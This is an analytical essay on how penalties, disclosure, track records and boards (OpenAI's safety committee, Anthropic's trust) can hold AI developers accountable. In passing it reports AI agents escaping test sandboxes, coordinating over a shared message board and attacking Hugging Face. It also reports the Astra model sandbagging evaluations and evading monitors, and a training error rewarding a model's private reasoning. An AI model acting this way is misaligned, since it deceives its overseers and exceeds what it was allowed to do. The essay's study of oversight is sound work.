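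Self-reporting also has limits. Kaplow and Shavell note that some offenders underestimate their chance of detection or don't know that they have done anything wrong. Others have good reason to think nobody will find out. If only three employees know of a failure and the developer puts the chance of detection at 5 per cent, it expects to lose $2 billion by keeping quiet and won't pay $10 billion to confess. The overseer could lower the penalty for confessing to $2 billion for everybody, but then care would save the developer only $40 million a year. The cap on what a developer can pay causes a similar problem. A company with $15 billion and a one-in-four chance of detection would confess only if the penalty for confessing were $3.75 billion or less.

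Punishing concealment separately therefore helps. Kaplow and Shavell mention a US law on hazardous substances under which failing to report a release can bring a fine or prison, apart from any penalty for the release itself. Making it a separate offence for a developer to delete logs or mislead investigators would increase the penalty for hiding a failure without increasing the penalty for the failure itself. Such an offence would not cover a company that honestly doesn't know what its agents have done.

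### Effort moves to what overseers can see

A developer manages many risks, and overseers can see some much better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer can measure only part of an employee's work. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of this kind of pay expect her to spend more time on the basic skills the test covers and less on curiosity and creative thinking. She may work harder overall and still give her pupils a worse education.

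In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides limited attention between tasks. When the reward for one task rises, the employee gives up more by spending time on the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable task should be. In some cases it is best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if one task is easy to measure. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and are then willing to divide their time as the employer asks.

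Suppose a developer faces two possible failures, each of which would do $10 billion of damage. Its public chatbot could give a criminal dangerous instructions, which overseers would detect with probability 0.9. An internal agent could also sabotage a research system, which they would detect with probability 0.1. The penalty for either failure, if detected, is $10 billion. A team of safety engineers costs $5 million a year and can lower the yearly chance of one of these failures by a tenth of a percentage point.

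A team prevents $10 million of expected damage a year on either risk, and society would benefit from hiring one for each. But a team working on the chatbot saves the developer $9 million in expected penalties, while one working on the internal agent saves it only $1 million. The developer will hire only the chatbot team. If it has a fixed number of engineers and each additional one does a little less good, it will move engineers to the chatbot until the last one there reduces risk by only a ninth as much as she would on the internal agent.

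Penalties can thus make the hidden risk larger than it was without them. Before the penalties, engineers were free to follow their own judgment about what was dangerous, and they may have divided their time sensibly.

An overseer could in theory correct this by dividing the harm by the probability of detection, which gives a penalty of about $11 billion for the chatbot and $100 billion for the internal agent. Few companies could pay the second, and a developer would gain a great deal by concealing a failure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest instead that an employer weaken the incentive on the visible task, or assign easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A developer could follow the second suggestion by giving internal safety its own staff and a fixed budget, and not judging that staff by the number of public incidents. Managers would still be tempted to take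 money from that budget before a launch, so a rule would have to protect it.

Constraints can also replace rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers restrict what employees may do on the side, especially when they can't measure the employees' main work well. Similarly, an overseer could forbid an AI developer from using a model internally for certain purposes until specified safeguards are running, but someone would have to check that they were.

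### Threats that would also hurt the overseer

A developer that expects the overseer to back down will discount the threat. Becker observes that most punishments hurt other people as well as the offender, since prisons, for example, need guards and buildings. A fine costs society little beyond the expense of collecting it, because somebody else receives the money. But he also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe.

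A fine large enough to close a frontier developer would hurt many people besides its shareholders. Customers would lose a service their businesses depend on, and a government that uses the company's models would be punishing one of its own suppliers. A board that halts a lucrative release may reduce the value of the organisation it is supposed to protect. The Swiss regulator's reluctance to use its strongest power against Credit Suisse, mentioned above, suggests that officials can hesitate even after years of concern.

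Suppose the developer believes there is only a one-in-ten chance that the overseer would impose the $40 billion penalty after detecting a failure. The expected penalty for a detected failure is then $4 billion. If the developer instead believed there was an 80% chance of a $20 billion penalty, the expected penalty would be $16 billion. The smaller penalty would deter four times as much, although in our example it would still be too weak to make care profitable.

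Overseers can make their threats more believable by having a range of penalties, so that they don't have to choose between a warning and closing the company. A law can also fix the penalty in advance and leave officials little room to waive it, but they then lose the discretion to go easy on a company that cooperates. Setting a lower penalty in the law for companies that report their own failures would keep part of the benefit of that discretion.

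### Punishing bad luck

Careful developers also have failures, though in our example their yearly chance of one is 1 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for careless developers. If half of all developers were careful and overseers punished every failure they detected, one in four of the punished companies would have been careful, and would pay $40 billion because of bad luck. A careless developer would have a 99.25 per cent chance of avoiding a penalty in any given year, and would wait about 133 years on average for its first one.

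Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that strong incentives often make people bear risk they would rather avoid, so people will stay away unless they are compensated for it. A careful company that dislikes risk might leave a useful line of business to a competitor that doesn't mind it. Many people also think it is unfair to penalize bad luck, which makes overseers less willing to do so.

Judging care itself avoids much of this, whether a court does it after a failure or an inspector does it beforehand. But inspectors make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell show that missing the guilty and punishing the innocent both weaken deterrence, since a careful company that expects to be punished anyway gains less from its care. If the inspector in our example recognised a careless developer half the time but also wrongly condemned a careful one 10 per cent of the time, care would lower the chance of a penalty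 by only 40 percentage points, and the required penalty would rise from $400 million to $500 million. Even then, a somewhat unreliable inspector needs a much smaller penalty than an overseer who waits for disasters.

### Where penalties for visible failures do work

A smaller penalty per incident can be enough when failures are minor but frequent. Suppose a careless developer's agents use passwords they shouldn't 12 times a year, and a careful developer's agents do so twice. Care again costs $200 million, and overseers again detect a quarter of the incidents. A penalty of $80 million per detected incident is then enough to make care no more expensive than carelessness. The careless developer expects to pay $240 million a year in penalties. The careful developer expects to pay the same total, made up of $40 million in penalties and $200 million for care.

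An overseer can demand $80 million from a company of this kind without endangering it. The company would pay $20 million for an incident it reported voluntarily. Luck also matters much less, because a careless developer with 12 incidents has only about a 3 per cent chance of avoiding a penalty for the whole year. Its managers will therefore see the consequences of their decisions while they still have their jobs.

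The threat of punishment works only if overseers can trace incidents to the right company. After the attack on Hugging Face, the authorities could not have punished anyone until they knew whose agents were responsible. Incidents that happen entirely inside a company are easy to attribute, but overseers may never learn of them.

The small failures also need to have the same causes as the large hidden ones. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May and the attack in July both depended on agents being able to reach each other from supposedly separate sandboxes. If any overseer had known about the board at the time, a penalty that made the company fix the isolation in May could have prevented much of what followed.

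Even when failures share a cause, the developer may not address it. Suppose the developer wants fewer penalties for agents that misuse passwords. It could narrow the agents' permissions, which would also make a serious break-in less likely. Or it could install a filter that stops the agents from using stolen passwords on other companies' websites, where a victim might notice, but leaves them unrestricted on its own servers. Either change would reduce the number of incidents that overseers see, and they could not tell from that number alone which one the developer had chosen.

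## What can an outsider infer from a developer's visible record?

Visible failures are useful even to people who don't want to punish anyone. A regulator deciding which company to inspect first, or an insurer setting a premium, wants to know how careful each developer is. The obvious method, counting the failures that have come to light, can identify the wrong company as the least careful.

### When the worse developer has the better record

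Suppose developer A has 10 serious failures in a year and reveals 80 per cent of them, while developer B has 30 and reveals 20 per cent. Outsiders see eight failures at A and six at B, so B looks safer even though it had three times as many failures.

An outsider who knew both percentages could divide 8 by 0.8 and 6 by 0.2 and recover the true totals. But nobody can calculate the percentages without knowing how many failures stayed hidden. If the outsider knows only that each company reveals between 20 and 80 per cent of its failures, A's eight visible failures could mean 10 to 40 in total, and B's six about 8 to 30.

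Comparing a company with its own past is no more reliable. If B cuts its failures from 30 to 20 the next year and starts to reveal half of them, its visible failures rise from 6 to 10, so it appears to have become much worse even though it has fewer failures and reveals a larger share of them.

Staff in English hospitals report mishaps to a national database. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) counted about 67,000 reports from acute hospitals for 2003 to 2005 and more than a million for 2013 alone. They attribute the rise to wider use of the system and greater willingness to report. They found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and either its mortality or its patients' satisfaction. Mortality is a crude measure of safety, so the reports may still be informative. But the regulator was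 already using reporting rates to judge hospitals, which Howell and colleagues advise against.

Staff may report only a very small share of incidents. *Incident reporting systems* describes a comparison in which only 15 per cent of the incidents that reviewers found in patients' charts were also in the hospital reporting system. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could estimate its reporting rate in a similar way, but an outsider does not have that access.

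Hospitals know how many patients they admit, so they can calculate incidents per admission. For AI, the total number of runs is rarely public, and even when it is, the rates may not be comparable. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's July test. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, but the difference is weak evidence about the developers, because some of the institute's agents also ran on an Anthropic model. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it counted milder misconduct.

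Public databases of AI incidents have further gaps. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best-known database covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses. Many entries also can't be used to judge any company, because none is named. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines 9,001 incidents, of which 3,828 involve malicious actors or misuse, and 1,706 of those have no named AI company.

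Much of what outsiders know depends on what companies choose to disclose. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to argue for better information-sharing requirements. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have proposed a common framework under which participants would disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. Shared definitions would make incident counts easier to compare.

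### Rankings and penalties that reward silence

A ranking by visible failures would put B above A. A fine of $10 million for each disclosed failure would cost A $80 million and B only $60 million, and B would owe $240 million if it became as open as A, so both companies would have a reason to disclose less.

The hospital data fit this weakly. Howell and colleagues found lower reporting rates where staff said the hospital punished people involved in incidents (a correlation of −0.18) and higher rates where staff said it encouraged reporting (0.26). These correlations are small and don't establish causation.

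Bad publicity can penalize developers for testing and publishing results, since a developer that does less of either avoids the headlines. Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune about the transparency of Anthropic's tests, objects both to hiding results and to turning every safety issue into a salacious headline. Goldman also admits that nobody seems to have worked out how to hold companies accountable while giving the public enough context.

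Lower penalties for self-reported failures, discussed above, would help. Rankings could also count only failures that a victim or an outside tester discovered, since those don't depend on the company being honest. These counts would be small because victims often don't notice the failure.

If careless developers also hide more, a visible failure can be a sign that a developer is careful. Take the earlier example, in which half of all developers are careful, with a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, and half are careless, with a 3 per cent chance. If overseers detect the same share of failures in both groups, three in four developers with a visible failure are careless. But suppose careless developers hide their failures better, so that overseers detect only 5 per cent of them, compared with a quarter of those at careful developers. Then 0.25 per cent of careful developers have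 a visible failure in a given year, compared with 0.15 per cent of careless ones, and a developer with a visible failure has a 62.5 per cent chance of being careful. An overseer would have to know something about each company's openness before it could tell whether a visible failure suggested care or carelessness.

Outsiders also can't judge how much safer a developer has made its systems by counting the flaws it has fixed, because a hundred fixes may make hardly any difference. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as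 many.

### What a clean record is worth

Doctors face a similar question when a new operation has gone well every time. Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate: if the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit this "rule of three" partly to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and call it very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations with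 no complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) put the rule in plainer terms: if none of n patients suffers a severe side effect, three of the next n quite possibly will.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 1 per cent. But this assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. If overseers detect each failure with probability q, a trial produces a visible failure with probability q × p, and the bound applies to that product. The bound on p itself becomes

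p = 3/(qn)

At q = 0.25, the same 300 trials give a bound of 4 per cent. An overseer would need 1,200 trials without a visible failure to get back to 1 per cent.

The formula also assumes that every failure has the same chance of detection. If a whole category of failures escapes notice, q is zero for that category and no number of clean trials limits their rate. For example, before Anthropic searched the records of its cyber evaluations in July 2026, it knew of no break-ins. Anyone who had treated this as a clean record of 141,006 runs would have calculated an upper bound of one break-in per 47,000 runs, or three in total, but the search found six. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, according to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), and counting three incidents instead of six runs puts the rate at the bound. Anthropic encouraged other AI labs to do similar reviews.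 Until a lab has done one, its silence about old break-ins is very weak evidence that there were none.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the developers of 25 out of 30 AI agents disclose no internal safety results, and known security incidents are public for only five of the 30. An outsider can't conclude from this that the other 25 agents have had no incidents.

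### When the bound stops applying

Zhao says such a calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the use in question, the system stays the same, and whoever judges the results recognises failures.

Developers change their models often, and 300 clean trials of last month's model don't put a bound on the failure rate of this month's. Methods exist for carrying some evidence from one version to the next, but an outsider who doesn't know what the company changed can hardly apply them. Outside assessments have the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues describe them as one-off snapshots, since companies frequently update their systems without giving the assessors renewed access.

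The bound can also stop holding when the company uses the same model differently. A customer who asks a chatbot about recipes doesn't test how the same model behaves when an engineer lets it edit the company's training code. Zhao's main point is that two people using identical software can face different chances of failure, because one of them happens to encounter the inputs that trigger a fault. An outsider can therefore infer little from a clean public record about internal deployment, where the model has other tasks and wider permissions.

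A thousand agents also may not amount to a thousand independent trials. OpenAI's agents shared a server and swapped advice on it, so once one found a way out, the others could follow. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

The same calculation applies when the stakes are higher, but the acceptable failure rate is lower. A rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a wrong opening time. For an agent that could delete a customer's database, an overseer might want to be confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. At q = 0.25, reaching that confidence would take 1.2 million trials without a visible failure.

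Rare and serious failures are often most naturally counted per year of operation, and no frontier developer has many such years on record. If a developer had one serious failure every year and overseers had a one-in-four chance of detecting each one, the developer would still have a 24 per cent chance of a clean visible record over five years (0.75⁵).

Years without a detected failure also do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If overseers detect a quarter of failures at both kinds of developer, one such year raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50 to 50.1 per cent, and ten raise it to about 51 per cent.

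### Which safety work outsiders can test

Outsiders can test some of a developer's safety work without waiting for it to fail. For example, anyone can ask a public model for help with a crime and see whether it refuses. Much of the developer's other safety work cannot be tested this way.

| Safety work | Trace it leaves outside | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | The model's answers | Yes, by sending requests |
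| Safeguards on public products, such as filters | Blocked requests and accounts | Yes, by trying to get around them |
| Training incentives (what the developer rewards a model for) | The model's behaviour, which could have many causes | No |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Figures that the company chooses to publish | No |
| Response to internal warnings | None, unless an incident or a leak reveals it | No |
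| Abandoned projects | None, or the complaint of someone who leaves | No |

Even the first two rows have limits. Outsiders can test a released model whenever they like, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that companies largely decide what else evaluators assess and what the public learns about it. A model may also behave differently in a test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to, can deliberately underperform in evaluations and evade monitors designed to catch this.

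Training incentives are even harder to infer from outside. Charnock and colleagues report that a technical error at Anthropic caused 8 per cent of training episodes to reward a model partly for what it wrote in its private reasoning. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful for spotting misconduct. Someone chatting with the finished model could hardly have discovered the error, and the public knows about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

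Published figures on monitoring can be accurate but misleading. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but this figure did not reveal the monitoring gap that helped the Hugging Face attack go unnoticed. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders cannot assess how effective Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring is overall from what the companies publish.

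Ignored warnings and abandoned projects may leave nothing for an outsider to find. The alert that OpenAI's staff received on June 27 became public only because a serious attack followed and the company wrote about it. If the agents had stopped by themselves, the decision to let the test continue would probably have remained unknown. Occasionally, a departing employee hints at such problems. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes", as Fortune (2024) reported. Readers learned that a senior insider was unhappy, but they could not check which work the company had neglected.

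Good decisions can be as invisible as failures. A developer that quietly drops a dangerous experiment gets no credit for it, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that never considered the danger.

### Christiano's standard

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI and all other AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He adds that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

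Christiano's standard is a sensible defence against trusting people's reputations. In the replies to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter trusted Christiano in particular to resign and say why if the job required it. Others doubted this, partly because he had once signed a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI and had not mentioned it publicly. He explained himself at length, and at least one critic found the explanation reasonable. Outsiders can't settle such a question about character, and his standard doesn't require them to. A director's presence on the board is not evidence that the company's monitors are running, however admirable the director is.

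The standard works less well for hidden risks. In the earlier example, two developers have identical public records, but only one reads its agents' logs. If "verifiable" covers only what anyone can check from outside, both get the same grade, and the developer that reads its logs gets no credit for the money it spent doing so.

An outsider can't learn much about how well developers are managing the danger that worries Christiano most by waiting to see what happens. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, though he stresses that these estimates are subjective. If the first is right, there is a 96 per cent chance that the year will pass without such a catastrophe, so its absence would be poor evidence that developers had been careful.

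Christiano also calls on developers to share evidence about risks and about how well their precautions work. Such evidence goes beyond public behaviour, but a company that selects it can leave out failures, such as a log that nobody read. For hidden risks, his standard works only if verifiable behaviour includes letting an inspector choose which records to examine. His statement is compatible with this reading but doesn't make it explicit.

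Outsiders may learn something from whether a developer agrees to such an inspection, even before it takes place. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 80 per cent of careful developers would agree but only 40 per cent of careless ones. A developer that agrees then has a 67 per cent chance of being careful, and one that refuses has a 75 per cent chance of being careless. Agreeing is therefore much stronger evidence of care than ten clean years could be.

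However, a developer may have good reasons to refuse an assessment. Charnock and colleagues mention that trade secrets could be at risk and that a court could force a company to hand over an assessor's report, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. They also warn that voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational harm while shielding those that don't take part. If these risks made careful developers as reluctant as careless ones, outsiders could infer nothing from a refusal.

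## Have boards with the power to stop a release constrained their companies?

Directors can question a developer's managers about how careful the company is instead of inferring it from the public record, and at some companies the board can stop a release before it does any harm. OpenAI's nonprofit board has had strong legal powers over the company for years. The board or its safety committee has formally used them on three publicly known occasions: the dismissal of the chief executive in 2023 and two later requests to delay a model.

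### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors accused him of being "not consistently candid" with them and believed this threatened the organisation's mission, according to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024).

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, gave examples on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. On her account, they could hardly tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the crisis, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that worries about product safety had not caused it. Both accounts could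 be true, since the directors may have lost trust in the person who supplied much of their information without having a particular dangerous product in mind.

Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive within five days of his dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. All but one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Caputo thinks their successors seem less worried about catastrophic harm from AI.

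The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. But OpenAI needed its researchers and Microsoft's money and computers, and the directors could not make the researchers or Microsoft stay. The board also gave the staff very little evidence, so employees had to choose that weekend between a chief executive they knew and a one-line accusation from people they may never have met.

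Staff and investors would probably accept a delayed release much more readily than the loss of their chief executive, since a company can delay a model by two months without anybody resigning. The events of 2023 are therefore only weak evidence about whether a board can delay a product, but they are better evidence that directors need to be able to explain a drastic decision to the people who have to carry it out.

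### How the safety committee got its veto

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was a member, so he helped oversee the company he ran. The committee began with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes.

That September the committee became independent of management, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. OpenAI's leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations before each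 major release.

At about the same time, OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan for a year. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to put the business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) controlled by the nonprofit.

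The agreements of October 2025 turned the committee's powers from a company policy into a commitment to two states. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The table lists the committee's powers under the memorandum with the California Attorney General.

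| Subject | What the agreement provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The committee oversees and reviews safety and security practices in model development and deployment | How OpenAI interprets "safety and security" |
| Approval | A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security | The wording of the contract, which is not public |
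| Halting | The committee can require safety measures, up to and including a halt to a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it | Whether it could also halt training or internal use |
| Information | The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else it receives on safety | What happens to information that never reaches the company's board |
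| Resources | The company must give the nonprofit the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs, without charge; if they disagree, the nonprofit's board decides | What the nonprofit has asked for |

On paper, the deal gives the committee what Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, described to LAist as a "pretty active role." But the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release, and much of the danger now arises before release. A committee that reviewed only releases might never have discussed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release that model. The committee's approval right could extend to internal tests, but outsiders would need to read the contract to find out.

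### Two requests for a delay

In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying the model, and that nobody had pushed back.

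This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever management proposes. In the quoted remarks, Kolter does not identify the models or explain why the committee wanted more time, so a request could have been anything from a two-day wait for a missing test result to a three-month halt over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee never asked for anything management strongly opposed.

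A pause at OpenAI may be management's own decision rather than the committee's. In August 2026 the company slowed some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Not For Private Gain credits "the company" with pausing work on Astra and doesn't mention a request from the committee.

In the Astra case, the committee also could not check OpenAI's protections against a standard that the company had set before it knew how much the safeguards would cost. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company intended to add safeguards for critical capabilities before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI classed Astra as critical before doing so. OpenAI did list protections for Astra, such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring, and promised to update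 the framework.

### Overlapping boards and part-time directors

When Not For Private Gain published its critique in September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. As nonprofit directors, the others supervised decisions they were responsible for as company directors. They must attend annual training on their separate duties to the two boards. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

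Some directors have other business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a later assessment by critics, adds that D'Angelo, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. D'Angelo's stake is relevant because OpenAI appointed him to its safety committee, and a long pause in development could reduce demand for chips. The stake doesn't prove that he has ever judged a model's safety differently because of it.

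One advantage of an overlapping board is that its directors attend the company's meetings, so they know its plans and can ask informed questions. A fully separate board might depend even more on summaries. The agreements let Kolter observe the company's board without belonging to it, which is meant to give him information while keeping him independent. But he is one professor with a full-time job elsewhere, which limits how much he can do with that access.

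The committee's part-time directors also seem to have little help. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money and run its operations, according to Not For Private Gain, but in September 2026 it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". This worries the critics because the nonprofit is supposed to supervise safety. However, Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, which is different from staff for oversight.

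If the committee has no staff of its own, the nonprofit's board shares the blame. Under the memorandum, that board's judgment prevails in a dispute over what it reasonably needs from the company. It could ask for ten engineers to read incident logs for the committee, and the company would have to provide them unless the request was unreasonable. No such request is publicly known, and one reason may be that most of the directors who would make it also sit on the company's board.

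The most serious gap in the public record concerns the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee that agents had already got out of their test environments. OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' message board when testing resumed on July 7, so they could not have told the committee about it. Unless the committee learned of it another way, its veto was useless at that point. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

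OpenAI has answered some related accusations. In November 2026, California sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation over the attack, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesman objects that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major lab has found. He points to OpenAI's published technical reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general. These are relevant to whether OpenAI has learned from the attack, but they don't answer the critics' questions about the committee's staff or what the committee knew.

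OpenAI could answer these questions in its first annual report on its mission. The agreements require a report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared when the September critique was published. Not For Private Gain wants the report to include when and why the committee asked for delays, how OpenAI told the committee about incidents, and how much funding and staff the committee has. The agreements require only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without disclosing any of this.

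### Christiano joins the committee

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

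He therefore votes on the nonprofit's board, which holds the veto. His expertise would help him notice a badly designed test or a missing result. His arrival also gave the nonprofit a second director who does not sit on the company's board, which the agreements required it to have within a year. *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline, but suggests that the timing had more to do with publicity after the Hugging Face attack. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

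Whether Christiano can get the information he asks for matters more than OpenAI's motive, though the company may well have wanted good publicity. The government also loses some of his expertise. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models, and the Foundation says he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI in that role.

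### Anthropic's trust after the stock listing

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promising to serve humanity. But Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different mechanisms to hold themselves to this promise.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share, which gives it power over directors but no veto over releases. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the trust now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Replacing directors might help correct a company that has been careless for years, but it would be a clumsy way to stop a release that is days away.

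The trustees also need to know that something is wrong. The terms Anthropic published in 2023 entitled them to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but this does not amount to a right to see failed safety tests. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders. The trustees may learn a good deal in that role, but how much depends on what those leaders want advice about.

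The founders hold the other special share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general stockholder matters, and that the seven co-founders still with the company each have one vote on how to use it. Public investors cannot outvote the founders on these matters and do not choose the trust's directors. The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly an eighth of the total at the time of the listing, so if they vote together they have about 56 per cent of the vote on these matters.

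Stockholders may be able to change the powers of Anthropic's trust. In the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority could do so without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over only after that.

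If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could use their votes to reverse a decision by the trust's directors to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to get Altman reinstated after the board dismissed him. Anthropic's trustees would know this beforehand, so they would probably use their power only if they expected a large part of the company to agree with them.

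Founder control also prevents outside investors from taking over Anthropic and forcing it to release a model early. The founders may care more about safety than the average shareholder, and the trust was partly their idea. But unlike the trustees, who by design have no financial stake in the company, each founder now owns more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A 10 per cent fall in the share price after a halted release would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper.

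The company's spending plans add to the pressure. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Only $70 billion of it is due within 12 months, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could therefore afford to delay a model by a few months, but it might not be able to afford a pause of several years.

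Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. The two positions are compatible as long as Anthropic is confident that its own models are safe. The trust would face its hardest decision if Anthropic's staff were unsure about a model and a competitor was about to release a similar one.

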